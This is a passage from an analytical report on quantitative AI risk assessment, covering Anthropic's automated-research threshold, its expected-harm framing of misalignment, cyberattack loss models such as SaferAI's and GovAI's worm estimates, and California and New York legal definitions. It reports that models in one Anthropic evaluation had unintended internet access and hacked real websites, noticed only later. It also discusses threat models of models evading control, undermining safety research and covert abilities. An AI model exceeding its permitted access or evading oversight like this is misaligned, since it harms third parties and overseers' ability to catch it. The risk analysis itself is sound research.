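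Anthropic considers the threshold met in either of two situations. The first is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The second is that Anthropic observes or expects AI to improve twice as fast as it would without significant help from AI. In the second situation, the current pace must be double the fastest pace Anthropic sustained over at least three generations of models without such help. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, explains much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

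The policy gives an example of what doubling the pace of progress means. In a normal year, a company might triple both its computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms, for a combined ninefold gain. At twice that pace, it would make two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). If computing power still only tripled, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient. That is three years' worth of normal algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3), so doubling the overall pace would require algorithms to improve three times as fast as before.

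*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why researchers would need an even larger boost. In Cotra's simple model, labour and computing power for experiments contribute equally to better algorithms, so progress grows with the square root of labour when computing power is fixed. Tripling the pace of algorithmic progress therefore takes nine times the labour. Cotra estimates that doubling the overall pace would take 4 to 9 times the labour at first, and perhaps 10 times after researchers have made the easier discoveries. Anthropic's staff informally report a boost of about 12 times.

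The threshold is therefore mainly a limit on speed, with a test of ability as an alternative. It does not include a probability of harm or an amount of damage.

### A survey with 50% as the lowest limit

In February, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as very low because it believed Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the work of its entry-level researchers. Opus 4.6 and earlier models had already passed most of the company's tests of autonomous work, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

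METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* identifies several problems with that survey. The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was a chance of less than 50%, so someone who put the chance at 40% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 0.1%.

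Five of the 16 people initially gave other answers. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never answered the question directly. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone, but warned that following up only with people whose answers implied more risk could bias the result.

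METR also objected that ruling out full automation doesn't rule out a dramatic acceleration, which could still happen if AI ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction of research.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated any dangerous field. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's report. Anthropic's "no" was probably right, but its survey couldn't distinguish a negligible chance from a substantial one.

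### The November determination

By August, the measured acceleration was close to the threshold. Anthropic's second Risk Report put it at "less than a factor of 2". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR saw the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. In the policy's example, a factor of 1.97 would mean a yearly gain of about 76 times instead of 81.

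In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July, the last day the report covered, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of that date was low. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not yet crossed it.

METR also examined Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving roughly twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a confidence interval from about 1.3 to 3 times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports these figures and adds that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. In the policy's example, the ends of the interval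 correspond to yearly gains of 17 times and 729 times, a difference that matters far more than whether the true figure is just above or just below 81.

The result also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump with the Mythos models and an otherwise steady pace. Including unreleased models brings the estimate to about 1.9 times. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, concluded from the published version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

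Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The announcement was in an amendment to its prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic wrote that it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner explains that both statements can be true because the policy counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it has observed.

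There is good reason to count expectations, because test results show faster progress only after the research behind it is finished. In an earlier amendment, Anthropic acknowledged that it had identified a past significant acceleration only afterwards. If faster research leads to still faster research, a late "yes" could leave little time to respond, while an early one mostly takes money and effort.

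However, outsiders can't check the forecast. The filing doesn't identify the future models or give the size and timing of the expected acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including forecasts for future models, because publishing it could help other developers move faster. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, warns that extreme acceleration may be hard to detect or rule out in advance, and that public evidence depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

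Anthropic's policy requires an outside review whenever a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model that has crossed this threshold. Anthropic announced that the company had met the threshold but didn't name a model that had, so a literal reader could argue that the requirement doesn't apply yet. Even so, METR has already reviewed parts of both Risk Reports.

### Harm that depends on other dangers

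Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons at least uses COVID-19 as a point of comparison. Its threshold for automated research has no such comparison, because faster research causes harm indirectly, by making other dangers arrive sooner and leaving less time to prepare for them.

In one example from Anthropic's August report, an authoritarian government builds a lead in AI that turns into a sudden military advantage. In another, models with dangerous goals cause "unbounded harm", up to people losing control of civilisation. Anthropic's staff did not agree on a probability for such outcomes, but the report calls them at least plausible once AI can do nearly everything that people do to advance research.

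A hypothetical example shows how much the harm can vary. Suppose that a dangerous ability would arrive in four years at the old pace, and that safeguards against it take three years to build, so they would be ready in time. At double the pace, the ability would arrive after two years, and the world would be unprotected for a year. If the danger were AI-assisted epidemics, that year would bring about 12,000 expected deaths by Righetti's estimate. At triple the pace, the gap would be 20 months, with about 20,000 expected deaths.

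If the safeguards took only a year to build, neither acceleration would cause any harm in this example. AI might also speed up the work on safeguards. The harm from a doubled pace therefore depends on which dangers are approaching and how fast people can prepare, and a "yes" answer gives no information about either.

According to passages from the August report that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic treats the threshold as a potential early warning. It is most concerned about AI research accelerating itself enough to produce a thousandfold to ten-billionfold gain within a year. Since the policy takes a gain of 9 times a year as normal, that would mean progress at about 3 to 10 times the normal pace. This whole range is above the threshold of 2 times the normal pace, and the policy has no further step above that threshold.

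Cotra calculates that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the current acceleration compounds. It may not compound, since experiments need computing power and new discoveries get harder to find. But even a modest probability of that outcome could account for most of the expected harm, and a yes-or-no threshold would give the same "yes" for a company on that path as for one whose pace had only doubled.

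Anthropic plans ambitious security research, comprehensive records of its AI development, systematic alignment assessments and stronger internal testing of its safeguards once the threshold is met. None of these plans depends on how far the pace has risen above 2. In its November filing, the company was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

Progress below the threshold can also be dangerous. In the policy's example, progress at 1.5 times the normal pace produces a 27-fold gain in a year, three times the usual gain, but still counts as a "no". If several companies reached that pace, society would have to deal with all of their models sooner, even though no company had crossed the threshold. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it may make sense to add earlier thresholds with milder requirements. It had not done so by early December, when the July version was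 still in force.

### Misalignment as expected harm

For misalignment, Anthropic tries to estimate the harm itself. The August report defines the risk as the total expected catastrophic harm from misaligned computations, minus the harm that safeguards prevent. A computation is misaligned if it can influence what the model does and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic has set for its models.

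Anthropic divides this risk into three kinds. Known misalignment is misalignment that the company has reason to think exists. The other two kinds are unknown: pervasive misalignment would appear in a broad range of situations, and context-dependent misalignment only in particular ones. The expected harm from each kind is a product of three factors:

Expected harm = probability that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of harm left unmitigated.

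This is a severity-weighted measure, and it also adds up small risks that a threshold applied to each use of a model would miss. Anthropic doesn't put numbers into the formula, however. It rates the factors in words:

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it occurs | Will safeguards prevent the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Likely, by definition | Low | Likely |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very unlikely | No rating | Somewhat likely |
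| Unknown and context-dependent | Low, combined with harm | Low, combined with probability | Likely |

The missing rating matters because a model misaligned across many kinds of situations could do the most damage. The argument also relies on models being unlikely to have strong covert abilities, and Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if models had them.

### From "very low" to "low"

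In August, Anthropic raised its overall rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but chose the higher rating because it had become less certain.

Mowshowitz points to one failure that supports the change. In an Anthropic evaluation, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic found out only later, in a review prompted by events at OpenAI. This delay is direct evidence about the third factor, since a company can't stop harm it doesn't notice.

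Mowshowitz notes that "low" was also the lowest rating consistent with the rest of the argument. Anthropic separately rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low, and the total risk can't be smaller than one of its parts. This would have been obvious with numerical estimates, because a total of $100 million a year in expected damage couldn't include $1 billion a year from engineered misalignment.

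The rating words are also easy to mix up. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 because the summary had called alignment risk "low" and the main text "very low". The August rise was also the difference between "very low" and "low". Readers can't tell whether that difference is a factor of two or a factor of a hundred.

### Multiplying uncertain factors

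Multiplying three typical values can greatly understate expected harm, even when each value is a reasonable best guess, because an estimate can be too high by at most its own value but too low by far more. The same asymmetry raised the average of Righetti's simulations well above their median.

Suppose the three factors are independent and lognormal, each with a standard deviation of 1.5 on the natural-log scale. Each factor then has a 90% range from about one-twelfth of its median to 12 times its median, which is wide but not unreasonable for events that have never happened. The ratio of a lognormal's mean to its median is e^(σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm. The mean of each factor is therefore e^1.125, or about 3.1, times its median. When the three factors are multiplied, their log-scale variances add up to 6.75, so the mean of the product is e^3.375, or about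 29, times its median.

Multiplying the three medians would therefore give about one twenty-ninth of the expected harm. This estimate would still look right most of the time, because actual harm would exceed the mean in only about one case in ten.

Two of Anthropic's factors, the probability and the unmitigated share, can't exceed 1, which reduces the understatement. If values above 1 count as 1, and the medians are a 1% probability and a 10% unmitigated share, expected harm is about 20 times the product of the medians. If the median unmitigated share is 50%, the ratio falls to about 10, because that factor can at most double. The size of the harm is limited only by the size of the world's population or economy. If harm follows a power law instead of a lognormal curve, the understatement could be much larger.

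Multiplying separate estimates of each factor can also understate the expected harm when the factors fail together. Suppose the whole argument depends on one assumption that has a 95% chance of being right. If it is right, the probability of misalignment is 0.1% and 10% of the harm gets past the safeguards. If it is wrong, the figures are 10% and 80%. Multiplying the more likely values gives an expected harm of 0.01% of the possible damage. The correct figure is about 0.41%, or 41 times as much, and nearly all of it comes from the 5% chance that the assumption is wrong. Multiplying the average value of each factor gives 0.08%, which is still too low because the factors rise together.

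This example resembles Anthropic's argument in one respect, since the claim about covert abilities supports many of the other claims. Raising the overall rating to reflect uncertainty was therefore right, but a one-word change in the rating can't show whether the increase was anywhere near large enough.

### Whether anyone can measure the sum

Mowshowitz accepts the formula but doubts that it is useful. He calls it an accounting identity, meaning that it is true by definition. Every misalignment risk is either known or unknown, and either pervasive or context-dependent. In principle, someone could add up the expected harm from each computation, but he doesn't know how anyone would do that or what they would do with the answer.

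He is right that the formula provides no evidence about the size of the risk. All the evidence has to come from the ratings, and several of those rest on Anthropic's general experience with earlier models. But splitting the risk into factors makes it easier to say where an argument fails. Mowshowitz mostly accepts that unknown pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. He rejects the claim that safeguards would be somewhat likely to prevent the resulting harm, because misalignment that nobody has detected probably hasn't been mitigated either. If Anthropic had published only the word "low", he would have had much less to disagree with. (He would be inclined to call the risk "medium".)

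Anthropic could also use the formula to choose between safeguards when the total expected harm is unknown. If new safeguards halved the unmitigated share and didn't change the other factors, expected harm would halve, whether it had started at $1 million or $1 trillion a year. But the formula couldn't show whether the remaining risk was acceptable, because that depends on the total.

Any such estimate also depends on what it includes. Anthropic considers eight ways misaligned models could contribute to a catastrophe, from undermining safety research to interfering with decisions in major governments. Mowshowitz objects that ruling these out does little to rule out dangers the company hasn't thought of. Anthropic's definition also excludes honest mistakes and carelessness. Mowshowitz argues that most of the harm in OpenAI's Hugging Face breach was incidental to what the agents were trying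 to do. If similar accidents became more common, total harm from AI could rise without changing Anthropic's estimate.

Outside reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the argument for METR, working only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

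### Weighing the risk against the benefits

Anthropic's policy requires each Risk Report to explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. This is close to the break-even rule for safeguards, because the company must compare expected harm with what people would lose if it held a model back. Few threshold designs require this comparison.

However, a verbal rating makes it very hard to compare a model's risk with its benefits. Suppose a misalignment catastrophe would cost $100 trillion. A yearly chance of one in 100,000 means $1 billion a year in expected damage, and a chance of one in 1,000 means $100 billion. Someone could reasonably call either chance "low". Benefits worth $20 billion a year would justify the first risk but not the second.

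The comparison also depends on whose risk the company counts. Anthropic could argue that its own models add little risk because other developers' models would create most of it anyway. The policy allows this argument, but if Anthropic finds that industry-wide risk is high and relies partly on the argument, it must also analyse its competitors, explain the benefits of continuing and report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

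The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, normally approve a Risk Report. When the argument about other developers plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve it too. Those extra conditions start with a finding that industry-wide risk is "high", a term the policy also doesn't define with a number.

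## Cyberattack risk estimated in money

Cyberattacks happen every day, and victims, police and security companies record what they cost. Researchers can therefore assign numbers to the factors that Anthropic would rate in words, and multiply them to get an expected loss in dollars per year. There is little data for a similar estimate of misalignment risk, because misalignment has never caused a catastrophe.

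### From a benchmark score to a yearly loss

A developer's evidence about a model's hacking ability often begins with a score on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. In the pilot study *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked security experts what such a score means for one step of an attack, creating working malicious software. They told the experts that a criminal group had a 25% chance of success without AI. They then presented five tasks from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking puzzles, and asked how the chance would change if each task were the hardest the group's AI could solve. The fastest human teams had taken between 7 minutes and five and a half hours on these tasks.

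The experts put the chance of success at 30% to 35% with the models of early 2025, and at 40% to 65% with an AI that could solve the hardest tasks. Only seven experts answered every question, and the researchers excluded two of those seven for misreading what they were asked.

The organisation behind the pilot, SaferAI, went on to model whole attacks. In December, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, published nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by leading states. Each scenario uses the same formula:

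Expected yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

Their most detailed example involves criminal groups of about ten people who attack companies with 75 to 250 employees. The groups use ransomware to lock a company's data until it pays, and also threaten to publish what they have stolen. To estimate the number of groups, the team started with about 700 ransomware affiliates and applied a series of filters, such as whether they attack companies of this size, which left about 10 groups.

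The number of attempts was harder to estimate because criminals don't publish their failures. The team estimated 150 attempts a year from a group's working capacity, 350 from its likely number of past successes, and 400 from the income needed to keep it together, and then chose 200.

An attempt has to succeed at nine stages, each with a success rate between 50% and 90%. Multiplying these rates gives a 6.4% chance of overall success. A successful attack costs the victim about $650,000 in recovery and an average of $165,000 in ransom, counting the 70% of victims who pay no ransom. With 10 × 200 attempts a year, the expected damage is 2,000 × 6.4% × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year.

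To check this figure, the team scaled up the groups' ransom income to an estimated 3,000 ransomware criminals worldwide, which gave about $600 million. This is reasonably close to the $813 million in ransoms that the analysis company Chainalysis reported for 2024. The comparison supports the estimate for typical attacks, but a single year's total provides little evidence about rare disasters.

The model accounts for AI through two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. BountyBench is based on 40 real software flaws. For each factor that AI might change, the team chose one benchmark and asked what the factor would be if attackers had an AI that could solve that benchmark's tasks up to a given difficulty. The table shows some of the answers, with ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

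| Factor | Without AI | With the best AI of late 2025 | With AI that solves the hardest tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 (1–40) | 12 (4–58) | 18 (5–64) |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 (75–500) | 215 (71–588) | 250 (72–712) |
| Success at the first uncertain stage | 60% (25–90%) | 66% (18–93%) | 77% (25–92%) |
| Recovery cost per success | $0.65m ($0.3m–$1.5m) | $0.70m ($0.28m–$1.84m) | $0.76m ($0.38m–$1.53m) |
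| Total yearly damage | $102m | $103m ($9m–$1.75bn) | $196m ($30m–$2.9bn) |

The total without AI is a simple product, while the other two totals come from a Monte Carlo simulation. The simulation draws a value for each factor from one expert's range at a time, multiplies the values, and repeats this 100,000 times. The most common results for these two totals were around $103 million and $196 million.

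The team calculated the risk without AI by multiplying the most likely values. Doing the same with AI gives about $260 million for the AI of late 2025 and $590 million for the stronger one, so comparing $102 million with $103 million would wrongly suggest that AI had made no difference. As in Righetti's epidemic simulations, the skew in the results also pulls the average up. If the totals were lognormal with the ranges in the table, the averages would be about $450 million and $780 million. Murray and colleagues do use averages when they report how much AI multiplies the risk.

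A developer could compare such an average with the cost of a safeguard, and spend more as the expected damage rises. The developer needs a threshold only when making a decision. However, Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet, because most come from simulated experts.

### How the models lose the tail

Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI in the small-company scenario. Each had to give 50 estimates with ranges and reasons, and the exercise took eight weeks and cost $10,000. For the other eight scenarios, and for the AI columns in the table above, the team asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different security experts.

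The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average. Their estimates of quantities such as damage or the number of attackers were up to 70% lower than the humans'. The human experts expected AI to increase total risk by much more than the simulated experts did, in some cases over ten times as much. The humans' results were so skewed that the average lay above the middle half of the simulated values.

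The model estimated that the AI of late 2025 reduced the risk in two scenarios, large-company ransomware and state espionage. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools might hinder the attackers. But they also tended to replace a wide, lopsided range with a narrower, more even one, which lowers the average even if the most likely value stays the same. Part of the apparent fall in risk may therefore come from leaving out the highest values in the original range.

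The shape of the distributions also affects the estimate. For quantities, the team uses a PERT distribution, which is defined by a minimum, a most likely value and a maximum. Its average is (minimum + 4 × most likely value + maximum) / 6. If the damage from an attack has a minimum of zero, a most likely value of $1 million and a maximum of $20 million, the average is $4 million. Lowering the maximum to $5 million reduces the average to $1.5 million.

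Murray and colleagues chose curves with limits to rule out impossible values, and set the limits to fit each expert's range. This works well for the number of attacks a small group can carry out, but badly for damage that could be a thousand times larger than usual. With a maximum of $1 billion, the average in the same example would be $167 million, however unlikely the expert thought a billion-dollar loss was.

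The simulated range shows how unsure the experts are about average yearly damage, not how much damage varies from year to year. If the experts all agreed that the average was $100 million, the simulation would give exactly that figure, with no range. It would do so whether attacks caused $100 million in damage every year or $10 billion once a century and nothing in between.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) want the method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* to support claims of the form "X% probability of >$Y" in annual damage. They also give the example of being 90% confident that expected yearly damage will exceed $1 billion. Expected damage is an average, so it can exceed $1 billion even if actual damage stays below that amount in 99 years out of 100. Estimating the probability that damage in a given year will exceed $1 billion would also require a model of how damage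 varies from year to year.

Murray and colleagues acknowledge most of this in their discussion of tail risk. They write that damage per attack probably has a fat tail, that people find it hard to estimate extreme events intuitively, and that modelling the tail separately would probably be more accurate. They add that decision-makers may prefer an estimate of the probability that losses exceed a given amount to an estimate of the expected loss.

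### How heavy the tail of cyber losses is

Survey figures that Murray and colleagues used give a rough idea of the tail. In an early 2024 survey of 5,000 IT and security leaders by the security company Sophos, the reported cost of recovering from a ransomware attack averaged $2.73 million, with a median of $750,000. If these costs followed a power law, the ratio of mean to median would imply a tail index, α, of about 1.18. Among companies with revenue between $10 million and $50 million, ransom demands averaged $1.7 million with a median of $330,000, which would imply an α of about 1.12.

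Those values are low enough for the largest losses to matter a great deal, but the ratio of an average to a median is weak evidence about a tail because a lognormal curve can produce the same ratios. Cases where recovery costs more than $75 million, a hundred times the median, would account for about 10% of expected costs under the lognormal curve and 39% under the power law. *Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity*, a 2022 paper on cyber insurance, is about how insurers that choose the wrong loss model also charge the wrong premium.

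Extreme value theory models the largest losses separately from ordinary ones. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) applies it to cyber losses and distinguishes heavy tails, light tails and tails with a fixed upper limit. SaferAI's damage curves have a fixed upper limit. When α is between 1 and 2, as the Sophos ratios suggest, losses have a finite average but an infinite variance, so even a large sample of past losses may give a poor estimate of the average.

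A limit on losses is reasonable for an attack on one small company, because a firm with $50 million in revenue can't lose $5 billion. The same limit doesn't apply to total damage, because one piece of software can hit thousands of companies at once. WannaCry and NotPetya did this in 2017. Both were worms, programs that spread from computer to computer on their own. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates that WannaCry caused about $1 billion in damage and NotPetya about $10 billion.

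WannaCry and NotPetya could both have been much worse. WannaCry contained an accidental off switch that halted it after seven hours, and NotPetya's designers tried to limit the damage to Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti think modest changes to the code could have raised the damage to around $100 billion. A curve fitted to the recorded losses would not account for these near misses.

None of SaferAI's nine scenarios involves such a worm. The team preferred attacks that had been common in the past, which gave it better data but also favoured attacks with ordinary losses. It did include sabotage of large electricity companies, with billions of dollars in direct losses. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not cover wholly new kinds of attack.

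Past attacks are an even weaker guide to the worst attacks on power grids. A July 2026 study by Matthew van der Merwe, summarised on GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page, considers a blackout affecting around 100 million people for roughly a week. That would be about 10,000 times more disruption than any cyberattack on a grid has caused. If disruption followed a power law with α equal to 1, an event of that size would be one ten-thousandth as likely as one matching the largest attack so far. With α equal to 0.5, it would be one hundredth as likely. Disruption may not follow a power law, because a nationwide blackout could require abilities that smaller attacks did not.

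### A model of one extreme attack

Halstead and Righetti of GovAI modeled the kind of worm that SaferAI left out. They multiplied the number of attackers who could make such a worm, the number who would want to release it, and the damage it would do. They concluded that the main obstacle is developing what they call an elite exploit, a tool that takes control of widely used software without any action by the victim. Willingness seems to be less of an obstacle, since individual hackers regularly released worms between 1998 and 2005, when security was weaker.

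They then asked what would happen if AI let 25% of moderately skilled lone hackers develop an elite exploit in three months, assuming anyone could download the model and use it without safeguards. Expected damage from the first major worm of the year would rise by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion. This estimate excludes any later worms that year.

With the Forecasting Research Institute, Halstead and Righetti also asked security experts and superforecasters directly, with 17 to 21 people in each round. The median estimate of the chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 roughly tripled with the new AI ability. Their median estimate of total expected damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. A yes-or-no question alone would have missed this increase in expected damage and measured only the tripling.

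Reporting the median respondent's estimate can still hide much higher estimates. If nine people expected $5 billion in damage and eight expected $100 billion, the median would be $5 billion and the average about $50 billion. The average isn't clearly better, because one careless answer can dominate it. Publishing all the answers would show readers whether a large group expects far more damage than the median.

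The assumed maximum also affects the average, as it does for epidemics. If worm damage above $1 billion followed a power law with an α of 0.5, raising the maximum from $100 billion to $1 trillion would raise the average from $10 billion to about $32 billion.

The median expert in the survey expected AI to provide this ability in 2031, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2029. Both groups answered before Anthropic developed Claude Mythos Preview, and Halstead and Righetti now call the forecasts conservative. They find it hard to rule out that a model like Mythos would already meet their description if it were freely downloadable and had no safeguards.

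### The dispute over narrow questions

A commenter on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, the SaferAI team's explanation of its risk models, argued that it would be better to show experts a new AI model and ask them directly how much damage it would cause. In the commenter's view, multiplying narrow estimates leaves out the most important considerations. Attacks could become more common if they were very profitable, or bring in less money as defenders improved their security and the easiest targets ran out. AI might also help defenders enough to reduce total damage.

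The modellers replied that experts find narrow questions easier and are more likely to interpret them the same way. Older research on expert judgement also suggests that splitting a question into parts improves the answers, although the modellers were unsure whether this applied to their own models. The critic objected that if experts agree on every part but disagree on the total, they must disagree with how the modellers combined the parts, and the model doesn't show that disagreement.

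This is a strong objection, and the modellers accepted much of it. They said their models' biggest drawback was probably being static. They also assumed that the factors are independent, which can make the average too low, as it can for misalignment, if the number of attacks and the cost of each rise together.

The modellers' better argument is that a total doesn't show where the risk comes from. Their models estimate which stages of an attack most often stop criminals, and how this changes as AI improves, so defenders can decide where to spend money. They would like to check the two approaches against each other. Halstead and Righetti used both on a small scale, and their own estimate was broadly the same order of magnitude as the median expert's and the median superforecaster's. This agreement is mildly reassuring, though the people surveyed had read an earlier version of Halstead and Righetti's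 report.

The critic also doubted that benchmark scores were very informative about the possible impact of Mythos Preview, and the modellers agreed that relying on two benchmarks was probably their main limitation. Once an AI solves the hardest task in both, the risk model gives the same estimate for every stronger AI. The top of the scale therefore has no upper limit, like OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity. The modellers are working on adding more realistic tests and records of actual incidents.

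### The restriction of Claude Mythos Preview

Halstead and Righetti point out that Anthropic's policy, unlike other developers' policies, has no threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic still limited access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of a leap in its hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Halstead and Righetti, who had not investigated the model's ability in depth, write that earlier models were good at finding software flaws but weak at developing ways to exploit them, and that Mythos was dramatically better at developing exploits.

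Anthropic could therefore respond to a cyber danger without a preset capability threshold, and could fit the response to the model. But it had not committed in advance to what capability would lead to a restriction or what would end it. A company under more commercial pressure could have released the same model without breaking such a policy. Anthropic's decision also did not depend on a published estimate of the damage it would prevent.

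The worm model offers a way to estimate how early access for defenders affects the risk. Halstead and Righetti asked respondents about giving trusted defenders a four-month head start before a model became freely available, an approach similar to Project Glasswing's. The median expert and superforecaster both thought this would reduce the risk, as would keeping the model private with safeguards. But respondents disagreed widely about how much, and several doubted that four months was long enough.

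A restriction that prevented half of an expected $1 billion to $10 billion in yearly damage would be worth $0.5 billion to $5 billion a year before subtracting its costs, which include the benefits that other users lose while they wait. The estimate would be too high for a company that planned to release its model with strong safeguards anyway, because the worm model uses a baseline of no further AI progress and assumes that nobody restricts access. It would be too low if other kinds of attack also became easier. Even a range this wide would let outsiders ask whether a restriction was proportionate, and it would show what Anthropic expected to change before lifting the restriction.

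### Many losses below a catastrophic line

A worm that causes $100 billion in damage would count as a catastrophe under most developers' policies. Ordinary cybercrime can add up to the same amount. CSIS's *Who Pays?* lists ransoms of $4.4 million from the fuel company Colonial Pipeline, $15 million from the casino operator Caesars and $19 million from a law firm. More than 5,000 payments of $19 million would be needed to reach $100 billion, and no single one would come near a catastrophic threshold.

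GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* puts the worldwide total at about $500 billion a year. Individuals lose about $200 billion directly, businesses lose or spend about $200 billion on attacks and their aftermath, and extra security costs about $100 billion. A 20% increase would add $100 billion a year. The full report, *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026), also considers how much AI would have to increase cybercrime to add $10 billion or $1 billion in damage. Based on the $500 billion total, those increases would be 2% and 0.2%.

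Losses spread over thousands of victims are easier to recover from than one enormous attack, and insurance can cover many of them. A $100 billion attack might also stop hospitals and payments at the same time. A developer could therefore reasonably give such an attack more weight than the same amount in spread-out losses. Giving the spread-out losses no weight is much harder to defend, especially since they recur every year.

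A threshold applied to each model separately can also miss an increase that several developers cause together. If ten developers' models each raised cybercrime by 2%, each would add about $10 billion a year in losses, for a total of about $100 billion. SaferAI's method counts such losses because it adds up small attacks as well as large ones. But its nine scenarios are too narrow to add up to a worldwide figure, and they don't divide responsibility among developers.

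The increase would also be hard to notice. GovAI's 90% confidence interval for yearly cybercrime costs runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion, so a rise of $100 billion would be small compared with the uncertainty. Official complaints cover only part of the damage because many victims never report a crime. Americans reported losing almost $21 billion in 2025, according to FBI figures cited in *Cybercrime losses passed $20 billion last year* (Cimpanu, 2026).

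GovAI relies on large surveys of victims to avoid this gap. Repeating the same survey each year could reveal a 20% rise even if the total remained uncertain, because an error that affects every year equally cancels out when researchers compare the years. To find out how much of the rise came from AI, they would also need evidence of how criminals used it and an estimate of how many attacks it helped defenders stop.

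## Legal definitions of catastrophic risk in California, New York and the European Union

California and New York both require AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk, and both define it by a minimum amount of harm from a single incident. If AI raised the cost of ordinary cybercrime by $100 billion a year, the increase would not count as catastrophic under California law unless one incident caused more than $1 billion in damage. The European Union sets no such minimum and asks companies to define levels of risk themselves.

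### The definition in California and New York

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online collection of AI laws and policies. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

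- giving expert-level help to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The definition depends on the model's conduct, the probability of harm and the amount of damage, but it sets a numerical threshold only for the damage. A developer who estimates the chance of a disaster at one in 10,000 a year has to decide whether that risk is "material".

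SB 53's list of covered conduct can exclude harm far above the law's minimum. If a hacker directed a model to write a computer worm that caused $10 billion in damage, the attack might not count, because the law covers cyberattacks only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. An earlier draft also covered models that assist in a cyberattack, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July 2025 analysis, *SB 53* (2025).

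New York adopted the same definition after amending its law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the condition that lawmakers amend it, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) gives the original threshold as 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, lowers the first figure to California's 50 people and uses the same list of conduct. Hochul signed the amended text in March 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

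### One legal class above the floor

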